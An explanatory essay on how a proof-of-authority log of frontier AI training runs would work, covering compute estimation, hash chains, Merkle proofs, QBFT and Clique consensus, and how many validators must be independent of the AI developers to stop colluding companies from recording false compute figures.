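# Proof-of-authority logs of frontier AI training runs when the developers are the validators

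## What the log would record and who would keep it

A proof-of-authority log of AI training runs would be a shared record of how companies trained and released their largest AI models. A fixed group of known organisations, called validators, would maintain it jointly. A company would submit an entry, such as the amount of computing used to train a new model. The validators would check and sign it, and the entry would become final once enough of them had signed. Any later change would leave evidence. Proof of authority is a family of consensus methods, which are procedures that separate computers use to agree on one version of a record. In this family, only listed validators may approve entries, and they stake their identity and reputation on what they approve.

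The obvious candidates for the list of validators are the developers, the companies that train frontier AI models (those at or near the limit of what AI can do). They are also the companies whose conduct the log would open to oversight. Proof of authority depends on most validators being honest and independent of one another, and that assumption is doubtful when the validators are developers.

No pilot of such a log among frontier developers is known as of December 2026, so this section describes a design assembled from existing parts. The nearest joint undertaking is a White House accord on audits and internal controls, reported in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Researchers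 are working on some of the parts. The research organisation FAR.AI counted over 100 researchers and engineers at a May meeting on how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

### Training runs, releases and compute

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and a training run sets their values. The developer's computers feed data through the model in batches and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Compute is the total number of elementary calculations, or operations, that this takes.

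California's frontier AI law, which the legal archive AGORA (2025) reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the same law, a developer deploys a model by letting a third party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Sharing it mainly for evaluation or further development does not count. A log that followed these definitions would need separate kinds of entry for training runs and deployment events, because a model that a company uses only internally never has a deployment event.

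An entry could hold a good deal more. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list compute, data, training techniques and deployments among the things that a verifiable report might cover. Compute is the simplest of these to put into a single number, and there are two common ways to estimate it. The European Commission (2025) sets out both in the annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

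C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration of the run in seconds, H the peak number of operations per second per chip, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the chips reach in practice. If L is measured in hours instead, N × L gives chip-hours, each equal to one AI chip in use for one hour. In one of the Commission's worked examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that makes about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

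The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to run a token forward through the model and about four more to work backwards and find how to adjust the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends checking one estimate against the other. The two are close with full disclosure, but can differ by up to a factor of two when an analyst has to guess some of the inputs.

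Which compute counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes safety evaluations and exploratory experiments whose results informed the staff but were not used to train the model. It accepts an estimate that the developer, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and it expects the developer to document the assumptions. The keepers of a log would have to set such rules before anyone could compare two entries.

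They would also have to decide how much detail to ask for. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages and totals instead of a log for every chip. That is sensible, but each entry would then contain only a handful of numbers, and a developer could misreport a run by changing just those.

### Seven validators and one false entry

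Suppose seven organisations hold the validator seats. A to E are developers, F is a cloud company that rents chips to several of them, and G is an outside auditor. In the strict sense, an outsider is neither a developer nor dependent on one for money or infrastructure. F is not an outsider, because developers are its customers, and whether G is one depends on who pays it.

Developer A trains a model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The run lasts 90 days. A submits an entry that gives 50.

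| | What happened | What A recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 40% |
| Duration | 90 days | 50 days |
| Chip-hours | 108 million | 60 million |
| Operations | about 1.6 × 10^26 | about 8.6 × 10^25 |

The recorded total falls just under the 10^26 threshold, which the real run crossed on its 58th day. The entry omits 48 million chip-hours, and the true total is 80% above the recorded one, far outside the Commission's 30% margin. But the two estimation methods can differ by a factor of two when an analyst has to guess, so an outsider with partial information might well attribute the gap to ordinary uncertainty.

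The case is invented, but its numbers are realistic. Erben and colleagues report that the H100 peaks near 10^15 operations per second, that utilisation is usually between 20% and 60%, and that the largest runs usually last two to four months. They date the first cluster of 100,000 H100s to July 2024, so 50,000 chips is a reasonable number too. Fifty days is a little short for a frontier run, but hardly short enough to prove anything.

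A could have reached the same total by recording all 90 days and putting utilisation at 22%. That figure is also within the usual range, and the entry would include all 108 million chip-hours. The shortened run is the easier lie to catch, because it leaves 40 days of chip use with no entry to explain it. It also limits A to declaring about eight more days of work on the same cluster before the model's declared total crosses the threshold too. The Californian total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that work would count.

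### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

The log would use four cryptographic tools. The first is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated. Someone who has the hash of A's entry can therefore tell whether "50 days" has since been changed to "90 days". This check depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

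A hash on its own does not keep a short entry secret. If the only unknown in an entry is the number of days, a rival can hash every plausible number and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing. The result, called a commitment, conceals the content until its maker reveals it, and the maker cannot later reveal something else.

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature on a particular piece of data, and anybody can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. This assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) builds audit records for AI systems from just hashes and signatures, and shows that forging such a record would require finding a hash collision or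 forging a signature. A's signature on the false entry would show that A's key signed the words "50 days", but it would not show how long the chips ran.

To protect the order of entries as well as their content, the keepers can link them in a hash chain. Each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry:

link(j) = H( link(j−1) ‖ entry(j) )

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If someone alters entry 3 in a chain of 1,000, link 3 changes, so link 4 changes, and so on to the end. Kao proves this by working backwards. If two different sequences of equal length end in the same final link, two different inputs must have produced the same hash somewhere along the way, which is a collision. Still, whoever holds the whole chain can alter an entry and recompute every later link in moments. Only someone who kept the old final link can detect the change from the chain,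 so it is useful to have other parties sign that link.

Checking one entry against a chain means recomputing every link that follows it. A Merkle tree requires much less computation. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the type of Merkle tree that operators of public website certificate logs use. An AI training log might have four entries, where d0 is B's training run, d1 is C's release of a model, d2 is A's false training entry, and d3 is A's release of the resulting model.

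```
            R
          /   \
       N01     N23
       / \     / \
     L0   L1 L2   L3
     |    |  |    |
     d0   d1 d2   d3
```

L0, L1, L2 and L3 are each the hash of one entry. N01 is the hash of L0 and L1 joined, N23 is the hash of L2 and L3 joined, and R, the root, is the hash of N01 and N23 joined. The rules put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Because R depends on all four entries, validators who sign it commit themselves to the whole log up to that point. R with its signature is called a signed root.

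G holds the signed root and wants to know whether A's entry d2 is in the log. A sends G d2 and the hashes L3 and N01. G then computes the hashes from d2 up to the root.

1. Hash d2 to get L2.
2. Join L2 to L3 and hash the pair to get N23.
3. Join N01 to N23 and hash the pair to get a root.
4. Compare this root with the signed one.

If they match, d2 is in the log exactly as A sent it. If A had sent a version with 90 days in it, step 1 would have given a different hash and the comparison would have failed. The two supplied hashes, L3 and N01, are the inclusion proof. G did not need to see B's run or C's release. The proof stays short as the log grows, taking about 20 hashes for a million entries.

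### Two existing formats for training records

Two research groups have recently applied these tools to training itself. Their designs differ mainly in who records it.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training ledger that sellers of training data could use to support their claims about the data's value. Before training starts, the trainer builds a Merkle tree over the identifiers of all the documents in the dataset and commits to the model's initial weights. After each training step, or at chosen intervals, the trainer adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in that batch, the model's scores on a test set and a commitment to the updated weights. A hash chain links the entries. At the end, the trainer has a short fingerprint containing the dataset's Merkle root, the first and last weight commitments, the number of entries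 and the last hash in the chain.

An auditor then checks that the document identifiers reproduce the root, the entries reproduce the final link, the first and last commitments match the expected initial weights and the finished model, and the recorded scores are consistent with the entries. Xu and colleagues say these checks establish the integrity of the record but do not show that anyone carried out the training correctly. Their prototype trained a very small classifier on 12 examples per subject area, so it provides no evidence about cost at frontier scale.

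A's false entry would pass all four checks because the ledger has no field for compute, chips or elapsed time. A could run the ledger faithfully through all 90 days, hand over the true final weights and still declare 50 days in the joint log. A smaller gap is that the root covers document identifiers, so A could change a document without changing the root unless each identifier is a hash of the text.

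*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Ghent University in which the training platform, rather than the developer, records the run. The record is modelled on the software industry's "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. The customer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings but cannot run any code on the machines. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the inputs, settings, software environment, resource use and outputs. It then hashes every file and signs the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature, and can check any single file against its hash.

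This comes closer to catching A, because an operator that runs the job itself knows how long the job took. But everyone now has to trust the operator, and in the prototype one key pair signs everything, so whoever holds the private key can sign whatever they like. Vandendriessche and colleagues also note that the record covers only the training step, that poisoned data in a valid format passes unnoticed, and that an attacker who broke out of the isolated environment could corrupt the process. They tested the platform on a single computer with one consumer graphics card, where making the record took about 0.4 seconds and the longest training jobs took about four minutes. The platform accepts only a few approved kinds of job and no custom scripts, which rules out frontier training as developers now practise it.

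They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. Without that backing, A itself or a cloud company like F would probably operate any platform big enough for A's run, and both already hold seats among the seven.

A joint log would sit on top of formats like these. Xu and colleagues mention, as future work, placing the ledger's fingerprint and a timestamp on a blockchain so that third parties could audit it. In the seven-validator case, the joint log would hold the fingerprint and timestamp, with seven keys instead of one.

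### Five questions to ask of the log

"Can we trust the log?" is really several questions, and A's entry gets a different answer to each.

- Is it unaltered? Hashes and signatures are good at this, as long as somebody other than the log's keepers has kept an earlier signed root. If A's entry went in as 50 days, a reader can confirm years later that it still gives 50 days.
- Is it the same for everyone? The keepers could maintain two logs, each internally perfect, and show one to a regulator and the other to the public. Laurie and colleagues concede that a misbehaving log operator can get around their auditing in this way. Kao proves a property called "non-equivocation", but it means only that two different sequences cannot share a final link. It does not stop anyone from signing two final links.
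- Is it true? A's entry is false on the day A submits it, and every tool described so far will preserve it faithfully. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same point about training data: "A blockchain record of provenance is not a proof of provenance". Some validator would have to know something about A's chips that A did not supply.
- Is it complete? A might have submitted nothing. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and there is no corresponding proof that every run in the world has an entry. Erben and colleagues likewise treat checking a declared amount of compute and finding undeclared runs as separate problems.
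- Can anyone be punished? A's signature makes it hard for A to deny having declared 50 days. To turn that into a penalty takes evidence of the other 40 days, and an enforcer, a body outside the log such as a court or regulator, with the power to demand A's records and act on them.

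## Agreement among a fixed set of known validators

Seven organisations that each hold a copy of the training log need a procedure for deciding which entries go in and in what order. Otherwise B's copy might put A's training run before C's release while E's copy has it after, or not at all. Hashes and signatures expose such a difference only once somebody compares the copies. A consensus protocol should prevent it, as long as the number of misbehaving validators stays below a limit that depends on the protocol. In Clique and Aura, two of the most widely used proof-of-authority protocols, a single misbehaving validator turned out to be enough to make the copies disagree.

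### Who may add to the log

Anyone can create a digital identity in a few seconds, for almost no money, by generating a new pair of keys. If every identity had a vote, one party could create thousands of them and outvote everybody else, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In *IBFT 2.0*, Saltini and Hyland-Wood (2019) sort consensus methods by how they prevent this. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, a participant must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation before proposing an addition, so influence depends on computing power. Under proof of stake, influence depends on the size of the participant's stake, usually in the system's own currency. Under proof of authority, only organisations on a list may make additions.

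For a log of AI training runs, the first two methods would favour whoever had the most computing power or money, and the largest developers have plenty of both. Proof of authority lets an organisation be a validator regardless of its size. In most current versions, all validators have equal power, according to *Proof-of-authority (PoA)*, a guide on the website of Ethereum, the blockchain that most of the protocols in this section were written for.

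According to the same guide, the reputation that validators stake is not a quantity, and choosing validators is "the normal human act of trust". Software can't confiscate a company's reputation as it can a cheat's deposit under proof of stake, so the penalty for cheating depends on what people do when they find out.

A database run by one organisation is a simpler alternative to all three, but, as Saltini and Hyland-Wood point out, that organisation can alter it unilaterally. Someone who had kept an old signed root could detect the change later. With seven validators and a sound protocol, a forger would also need accomplices, and a designer can calculate how many.

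### Clique: taking turns

*EIP-225* (Szilágyi, 2017) proposed Clique after attackers disrupted Ropsten, a public test network for Ethereum. Ropsten used proof of work, which is only as secure as the computing power behind it. Ropsten had little computing power because its currency had no value, so the attackers could easily flood it with enormous transactions. Clique replaced proof of work with a list of authorised signers, the validators.

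Validators add entries in blocks. A block is a batch of entries together with the hash of the previous block, so the blocks form a hash chain. In Clique a single validator's signature is enough to make a block valid. With the seven validators A to G, it works like this:

1. Clique puts the validators in a fixed order and numbers the blocks. The remainder when the block number is divided by seven determines whose turn it is. Block 700 belongs to A, block 701 to B, and so on.
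2. B waits until at least 15 seconds after block 700 (the suggested interval), then signs block 701 and sends it to everyone. Because B signed in turn, the block has a score of 2.
3. If B is offline, another validator may sign block 701 instead, for a score of 1. Szilágyi suggests that stand-ins wait for a random time first, up to 3.5 seconds with seven validators, so that they do not all sign at once.
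4. No validator may sign more than one block in any floor(N/2) + 1 consecutive blocks, where N is the number of validators and "floor" means rounding down. For seven validators that is one block in four. After signing block 700, A has to wait until block 704.
5. Two validators may still sign rival versions of the same block, and the chain then splits into two branches. Everyone follows the branch with the higher total score. Entries on the other branch drop out of the log unless somebody submits them again.

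The limit in step 4 protects votes on membership. Validators can vote to expel one another, and a group that feared expulsion might refuse to build on any block containing a vote against one of its members. If the group holds three of the seven seats, it runs out of permitted signers after three blocks and has to wait for another validator to sign. If it holds four, it can sign in rotation indefinitely and ignore the other three validators. Szilágyi accepts this, writing that "it's game over anyway" once malicious validators control 51% of the signing accounts.

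A validator may attach one vote to each block it signs, either to admit a newcomer or to expel a current validator. The change takes effect as soon as floor(N/2) + 1 validators agree, which is four of the seven. Pending votes lapse every 30,000 blocks, or a little over five days at 15 seconds a block. The votes are meant to let an honest majority remove a validator that misbehaves or whose key somebody has stolen, but a dishonest majority can also use them to remove an honest validator.

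Clique's main drawback for a log is that entries never become final at a definite point. An entry gets safer as more validators sign blocks on top of it, and users commonly treat it as settled once more than half of them have done so. But a slow network can cause the chain to branch even when every validator is honest. An earlier version of *Proof of authority consensus*, part of the manual for Besu, an open-source program that runs Ethereum nodes, warned Clique users to expect the chain to split and rearrange itself. A regulator who had read A's entry might not find it in the same place the next day.

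### QBFT: voting before anything is final

QBFT belongs to a different family of protocols, in which the validators vote on a block before any of them adds it. The family goes back to PBFT (practical Byzantine fault tolerance), which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, an industry association, published the *QBFT Blockchain Consensus Algorithm Specification*, which builds on the protocol that Moniz described in *The Istanbul BFT Consensus Algorithm* (2020). IBFT 2.0, a closely related protocol, has nearly the same steps.

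Suppose A has submitted its false entry, which gives 50 days instead of 90, and it is C's turn to propose a block. The quorum is five.

1. C puts the entry in a block and sends the block to all the validators.
2. Each validator checks that it is C's turn and that the block is valid, and sends everyone a signed "prepare" message containing the block's hash. This is the first vote.
3. A validator that has received five matching prepare messages sends everyone a signed "commit" message. This is the second vote.
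4. A validator that has received five matching commit messages attaches the five signatures to the block and adds it to its copy of the log. The entry is now final.

The signatures stay with the block, so an auditor who took no part in the vote can check them years later against the list of validators. In IBFT 2.0, a node that joins late runs this check on every block it downloads.

The first vote ensures that only one version can win. The second is needed in case the process is interrupted partway. Suppose B has received five commits and regards A's entry as final, but the network fails before anyone else gets that far. The validators' timers run out, and D takes over as proposer. If D could now propose a different block for the same position, B's copy would permanently differ from everyone else's.

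QBFT prevents this by making D collect messages from five validators before proposing a block. Each validator reports, with proof, any block for which it had already seen five prepares. If there is such a block, D has to propose it again, and if there are several, D has to propose the one from the latest attempt. Five validators sent commits to B, and at most two of them were dishonest, so at least three honest validators had seen the five prepares. D's five messages can leave out only two of the seven validators, so at least one message comes from those three, and D will learn of A's entry. D also has to attach the messages to the new proposal, so if D ignores what they contain, the honest validators will notice and refuse to vote for the proposal.

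A small group can reach agreement with little delay or network traffic. Moniz counts three message delays from proposal to decision when the network is working well. Traffic grows with the square of the number of validators, but is still manageable with seven. Besu's *Configure QBFT consensus* gives a time of around one second from proposing a block to adding it, even with validators spread around the world. This is much faster than a training log needs, since it might get only a few entries a week.

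### How large the quorum has to be

The number five comes from two conditions. Let N be the number of validators, q the quorum, and b the number of dishonest validators, which may lie, sign contradictory statements or stay silent. An honest organisation counts as dishonest if a thief is using its key, because the signatures look the same.

The first condition is for consistency, the guarantee that no two honest readers see conflicting final records. Suppose one set of q validators finalises the 50-day version of A's entry and another set of q finalises a 90-day version for the same position. The two sets have 2q members between them, but there are only N validators, so at least 2q − N validators belong to both. If that number is greater than b, at least one of the validators in both sets is honest. An honest validator never signs two versions, so the situation cannot arise. Consistency therefore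 needs

2q − N > b

The second condition is for progress, the guarantee that valid entries eventually get in. All b dishonest validators may stay silent, and then the honest ones have to make up a quorum by themselves:

N − b ≥ q

With N = 7, q = 5 and b = 2, the first condition gives 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, which is greater than b. The second gives 7 − 2 = 5, which equals the quorum and is therefore just enough. Together, the conditions require N > 3b, so seven validators can tolerate two dishonest ones but not three, whatever the quorum. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fast finality in blockchains, gives the same bound for PBFT as N ≥ 3f + 1, where f is the number of dishonest validators and the quorum is 2f + 1.

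The bound applies to a log that must have both properties against the same number of dishonest validators. A designer who cares more about one of them can choose differently:

| Quorum out of seven | Dishonest validators tolerated for consistency | Silent validators tolerated for progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

A payment system has to keep running, so a quorum of five is sensible there. In a training log, a week's delay in adding an entry would do little harm, but two conflicting records of one training run would defeat the log's purpose. A quorum of six therefore looks attractive, though any two validators could then halt the log by switching off their servers. It would also require changing the software, since QBFT computes the quorum from the number of validators, N. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance's formula is floor((2N − 1)/3) + 1, and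 Moniz's is floor((N + f)/2) + 1, where f is the largest number of dishonest validators that N permits. Both give five for seven validators.

Protocols for agreement among known validators are easy to get wrong. Saltini and Hyland-Wood report that in the first version of IBFT, six honest validators could split into two groups of three, each extending its own chain. Three signatures must have been enough to add an entry, so the minimum overlap between two signing groups was 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 validators. They also report that one dishonest validator might be able to remove an entry that was already final. According to Moniz, a later revision fixed the disagreements but introduced a way for the protocol to get stuck.

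In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. Moniz's protocol gets round this by assuming that after some unknown time, messages arrive within some fixed delay. Until then the log may stall, but it won't contain conflicting entries. Besu's maintainers warn that the network stops producing blocks when more than a third of validators stop taking part. With seven validators, three that have broken down or walked out are enough to stop the log. The maintainers also warn that recovery may take a long time because the waiting period doubles after every failed attempt. The quickest remedy is to restart every validator.

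#### The lower bar for expelling a validator

Both conditions assume a fixed list of validators, but QBFT lets the validators change the list. The usual method comes from Clique, according to the *IBFT Consensus Overview* in the manual for GoQuorum, another Ethereum program. Admitting or expelling a validator requires the agreement of more than half of the validators, which is four of the seven, while finalising an entry requires five.

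Suppose four validators collude. They are one short of a quorum, so they can't finalise anything without help. But each can include a vote to expel G in the blocks it proposes. The other validators will sign those blocks if they follow the protocol, because a vote about membership does not make a block invalid. Once G is out, N is six and the formula gives a quorum of four, so the colluders can finalise blocks on their own.

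A fairly easy fix is to manage the validator list through a smart contract, a program stored on the chain, which Besu also allows a network to do with its own rules. The organisers of a training log could require six votes to expel a validator, or the consent of somebody outside the group. They would have to set this rule beforehand, because the default is a simple majority.

### One dishonest validator out of nine

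Clique and Aura have no separate vote. Aura, short for "authority round", assigns each validator a time slot. Users treat an entry as final once more than half of the validators have signed blocks from that entry onwards, so q is in effect a bare majority, four out of seven. Two groups of four can share just one member, so the first row of the table applies and the protocol tolerates no dishonest validators. If A is the shared member and messages between the two groups are slow, one group could accept the 50-day entry while the other accepts a 90-day one.

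Ekparinya, Gramoli and Jourjon (2019), in *The Attack of the Clones Against Proof-of-Authority*, tested whether this weakness matters in practice. They built private test networks with nine signing keys, one held by a dishonest validator, and ran then-current versions of the two main Ethereum programs. The attacker could also briefly interrupt communication between two groups of validators. They counted an attack as successful if one group accepted a payment as final but, after the groups reconnected, the attacker's branch replaced the one containing that payment.

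On Aura, the attack succeeded in all 30 runs of each setting once the interruption lasted long enough. On Clique, it took about half as long and succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, depending largely on which validators were in which group. The researchers told both programs' security teams about the attack before publishing, and both teams acknowledged that it was possible.

The payment vanished even though eight of the nine validators were honest. Aura's documentation had claimed that it could tolerate up to 50% malicious nodes, but the first condition was not met, because 2 × 5 − 9 = 1, which is not greater than 1. In a training log, the equivalent would be a training run that a regulator saw as final but that was later missing from the log or recorded with a different length.

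The result depends on delayed messages. If every message arrived within a known time, an honest majority could be enough, as Ekparinya and colleagues note. Seven large companies with good network connections might meet that condition, unless one of them delayed messages deliberately. The cloud company F may well host some of the other validators' servers and could then delay their messages, so it seems unwise to rest the log's consistency on timely delivery.

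Ekparinya and colleagues give the range of safe quorums as (n + t)/2 < |V| < n − t, where n is the number of validators, t the number of dishonest ones and |V| the size of the quorum. The left inequality is the consistency condition in another form. The right one is stricter than the progress condition, because it excludes a quorum of exactly n − t. With seven validators, two of them dishonest, no quorum would qualify, since no whole number lies between 4.5 and 5. The strictness looks like a mistake, because the paper's own example has nine validators, two of them dishonest, and a quorum of seven, which is exactly n − t. In that example, the seven honest validators finalise a transaction without help.

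They propose two kinds of repair. The first keeps Aura but raises the quorum. An initial version, which the xDai blockchain adopted, required more than two thirds of the validators. That makes conflicting records impossible as long as fewer than a third are dishonest, but too high a quorum can halt the chain, so the refined version also sets an upper limit. The second replaces Aura with a protocol like PBFT, which was designed for arbitrary delays. Both repairs involve a trade-off. During a long interruption, a repaired Aura lets at most one side finalise entries, and possibly neither, whereas the original would have let both sides continue and finalise conflicting entries.

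### Where the protocols stand in 2026

Clique also had trouble making progress, even without an attacker. *EIP-3436* (Ferrin, 2021) reports that Goerli, a public Ethereum test network running Clique, halted more than once while over half of its validators were active, which should not happen under Clique's rules.

One of the two patterns that Ferrin describes involves eight validators, each allowed to sign one block in five. Validator 7 signs a block, and then 7 and 8 go offline. Validators 1, 3 and 5 build one branch of three blocks, and 2, 4 and 6 build another. The branches have the same length and score, and most of the programs on the network kept the branch they saw first. Validators 1, 3 and 5 have signed too recently to extend the first branch. Validators 2, 4 and 6 could extend it, but they are on the second branch, where they have also signed too recently. Although six of the eight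 validators are online, none can add a block until 7 or 8 returns. In a worse variant, 7 and 8 return and extend one branch each, and then only a manual rollback can resolve the deadlock.

Ferrin proposed breaking ties by higher total score, then by shorter chain, then by the signers' places in the rotation, and finally by lowest block hash. The proposal never became part of the standard, and its official status is "stagnant".

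Besu's maintainers have since dropped Clique. Besu's *Configure Clique consensus* already described it as "not suitable for production environments". From version 25.12.0, users could still follow existing Clique networks but could no longer validate on them or start new ones. Version 26.4.0, released in April 2026, removed Clique except for some support for reading networks that began on it and later moved to proof of stake. The cloning study does not seem to have been the reason. *A Deep Dive into Besu Milestones*, from LF Decentralized Trust, the foundation that hosts Besu, lists the end of Clique block production under simplification, with several unrelated features.

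Besu still supports QBFT and IBFT 2.0, and its maintainers recommend QBFT for private networks. The Enterprise Ethereum Alliance wrote the QBFT specification in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs, and credits Roberto Saltini, who had found the flaws in the first IBFT, with the formal verification. QBFT is therefore a good starting point for a new training log. Introductory material may be outdated, since Ethereum's own guide to proof of authority still presented Clique as the standard version as late as April 2026.

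### What the validators agree on

When QBFT works as intended, the validators agree on the content and order of the entries. This answers one question about A's entry, which is whether it is the same for everyone. As long as no more than two of the seven validators are dishonest, every reader who checks the signatures will see the same recorded length for A's training run, 50 days.

The protocol tests whether a block is valid, but its users must supply the test. In Moniz's description, the protocol guarantees only that a final value satisfies an "externally provided predicate", a yes-or-no test. His example is a blockchain whose blocks must contain legitimate transactions. The QBFT specification lists this test under "undefined functions". The test's inputs are the chain so far and the proposed block.

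The organisers of a training log could write a thorough test that checks that A signed the entry, that no field is empty, that the run is not already in the log, and that the figures are consistent. A's entry would pass, because its figures for chips, days and chip-hours agree. Neither the chain nor the block records the missing 40 days, so no test with only those two inputs can find them.

A validator might know from another source that an entry is wrong. For example, F might have rented the chips to A and billed for 90 days. F can refuse to vote, but the quorum is five, so the entry still becomes final if five of the other six validators sign it. Stopping it would take three refusals. The finished block would not record F's objection, because QBFT attaches only as many signatures as the quorum requires. A reader who sees five signatures out of seven cannot tell whether the other two validators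 objected, were offline or were a fraction of a second late.

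## How many validators must be independent of the developers

Seven validators with a quorum of five can tolerate two dishonest ones. If all the developers might act together, they and the firms that depend on them can safely hold only two seats, and outsiders need the other five. The validators in the example log are five developers, the cloud company F and the auditor G, and only G might be an outsider.

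### Separate names, keys and servers are not enough

Two validators are independent if failure or cheating by one does not make failure or cheating by the other more likely. Separate names, keys and servers do not establish this, because a company could set up two subsidiaries, each with its own key and server, and still control both.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced the protocol from which QBFT descends, explicitly assumes that validators fail independently. For this to hold when someone is attacking the system, the paper recommends that each validator run a different version of the software on a different operating system, with a different root password and a different administrator. These measures were meant to protect against intruders. When developers keep the log, each validator also needs a different owner and a different source of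 income.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that the guarantees follow from a limit on the number of faulty validators and from the overlap between quorums, without any statistical assumptions. If no more than two of the seven validators are dishonest, the log stays consistent regardless of how they became dishonest. Independence is the reason to believe that the number won't exceed two.

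A rough calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each validator has a 5% chance of being dishonest in a given year. If all seven are independent, the chance that three or more are dishonest in the same year is about 0.4%. If A to E all follow a single decision that has a 5% chance of being dishonest, that chance rises to 5%, about 13 times higher, even though the log still has seven names and seven keys.

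Extra copies of the log don't help if the same developers control them. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) make this point about replicas in *IA-CCF*, a design for ledgers that groups of organisations run jointly. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* reaches the same conclusion about backups, which need to be independent "geographically, administratively, and otherwise".

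### Counting the seats

The table applies the two quorum conditions to seven validators and a quorum of five. It assumes the worst case, in which every outsider is honest and all the other validators collude. The last column assumes QBFT's default rule, under which more than half of the validators can change the validator list.

| Outsiders | Colluders | Can the colluders finalise entries alone? | Can they get conflicting records signed? | Can they block an entry? | Can they change the list of validators? |
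|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2 | No | No | No | No |

If G is the only validator independent of the developers, the other six, A to F, have one more signature than they need to finalize an entry. They can therefore finalize a false entry from A even if G refuses to sign it.

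Suppose two outsiders, H and J, replace E and F. The remaining colluders, A to D, have four signatures and need a fifth, so no entry becomes final unless at least one outsider signs it. This is an improvement, because the three outsiders could keep the 50-day entry out by refusing to sign it if they knew that A had trained for 90 days.

But the four colluders can still get two conflicting records signed. When it is A's turn to propose a block, A sends G one that gives 50 days and sends H one for the same position that gives 90. A, B, C and D vote for both. G sees five matching votes, its own and the four colluders', and adds the 50-day version to its copy. H does the same with the 90-day version. Neither G nor H has broken a rule, since each signed only one version. They would discover the conflict if they compared copies, but both copies would carry five valid signatures.

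Preventing this takes five outsiders, because two colluders would then need three outsiders for each version, or six in total. With only four outsiders, three colluders can recruit two for each version.

Three colluders can keep out a single entry without shutting down the log. They refuse to vote for any block that contains the entry, wait for the timer to run out, and approve a later block without it. They could, for example, block a correction in which G reported that A's run had lasted 90 days. With five outsiders, the two remaining colluders can't do this either, because the outsiders make a quorum by themselves.

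Even five outsiders would probably sign the 50-day entry if they knew nothing about A's chips.

### A higher quorum or more seats

If the organisers can find only three outsiders, they could raise the quorum to six. A to D could then no longer get conflicting records signed, because they would need two outsiders for each version and there are only three.

A quorum of six also lets any two validators stop the log by staying silent. A would need only one ally to keep an entry out, and a developer with something to hide may welcome a stoppage. A quorum of six therefore makes sense only if somebody outside the log treats a stoppage as a reason to investigate.

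The other possibility is to add seats. Because the total must exceed three times the number of colluders, there must be at least one more outsider than twice the number of colluders. If A to F all keep their seats and could all collude, the log needs 13 outsiders, which makes 19 validators in total and a quorum of 13. A small increase would not help, because eight or nine validators still tolerate only two dishonest ones, and tolerating three requires ten.

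The software could handle 19 validators. Hyperledger Besu's *Configure IBFT 2.0 consensus* reports that the protocol ran with up to 30 validators in tests without slowing down. Finding 13 suitable organisations is harder. Shamis and colleagues mention that the Diem Association, a consortium behind a planned digital currency, had 26 members, which limited it to at most 26 independent replicas, and that other consortia are smaller.

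Giving the developers fewer seats would be much easier than finding 13 outsiders. A developer doesn't need to be a validator to submit entries or keep a copy of the log. Two developer seats out of seven would let the industry watch the process from inside and leave only five seats to fill with outsiders.

### Nine seats and one company

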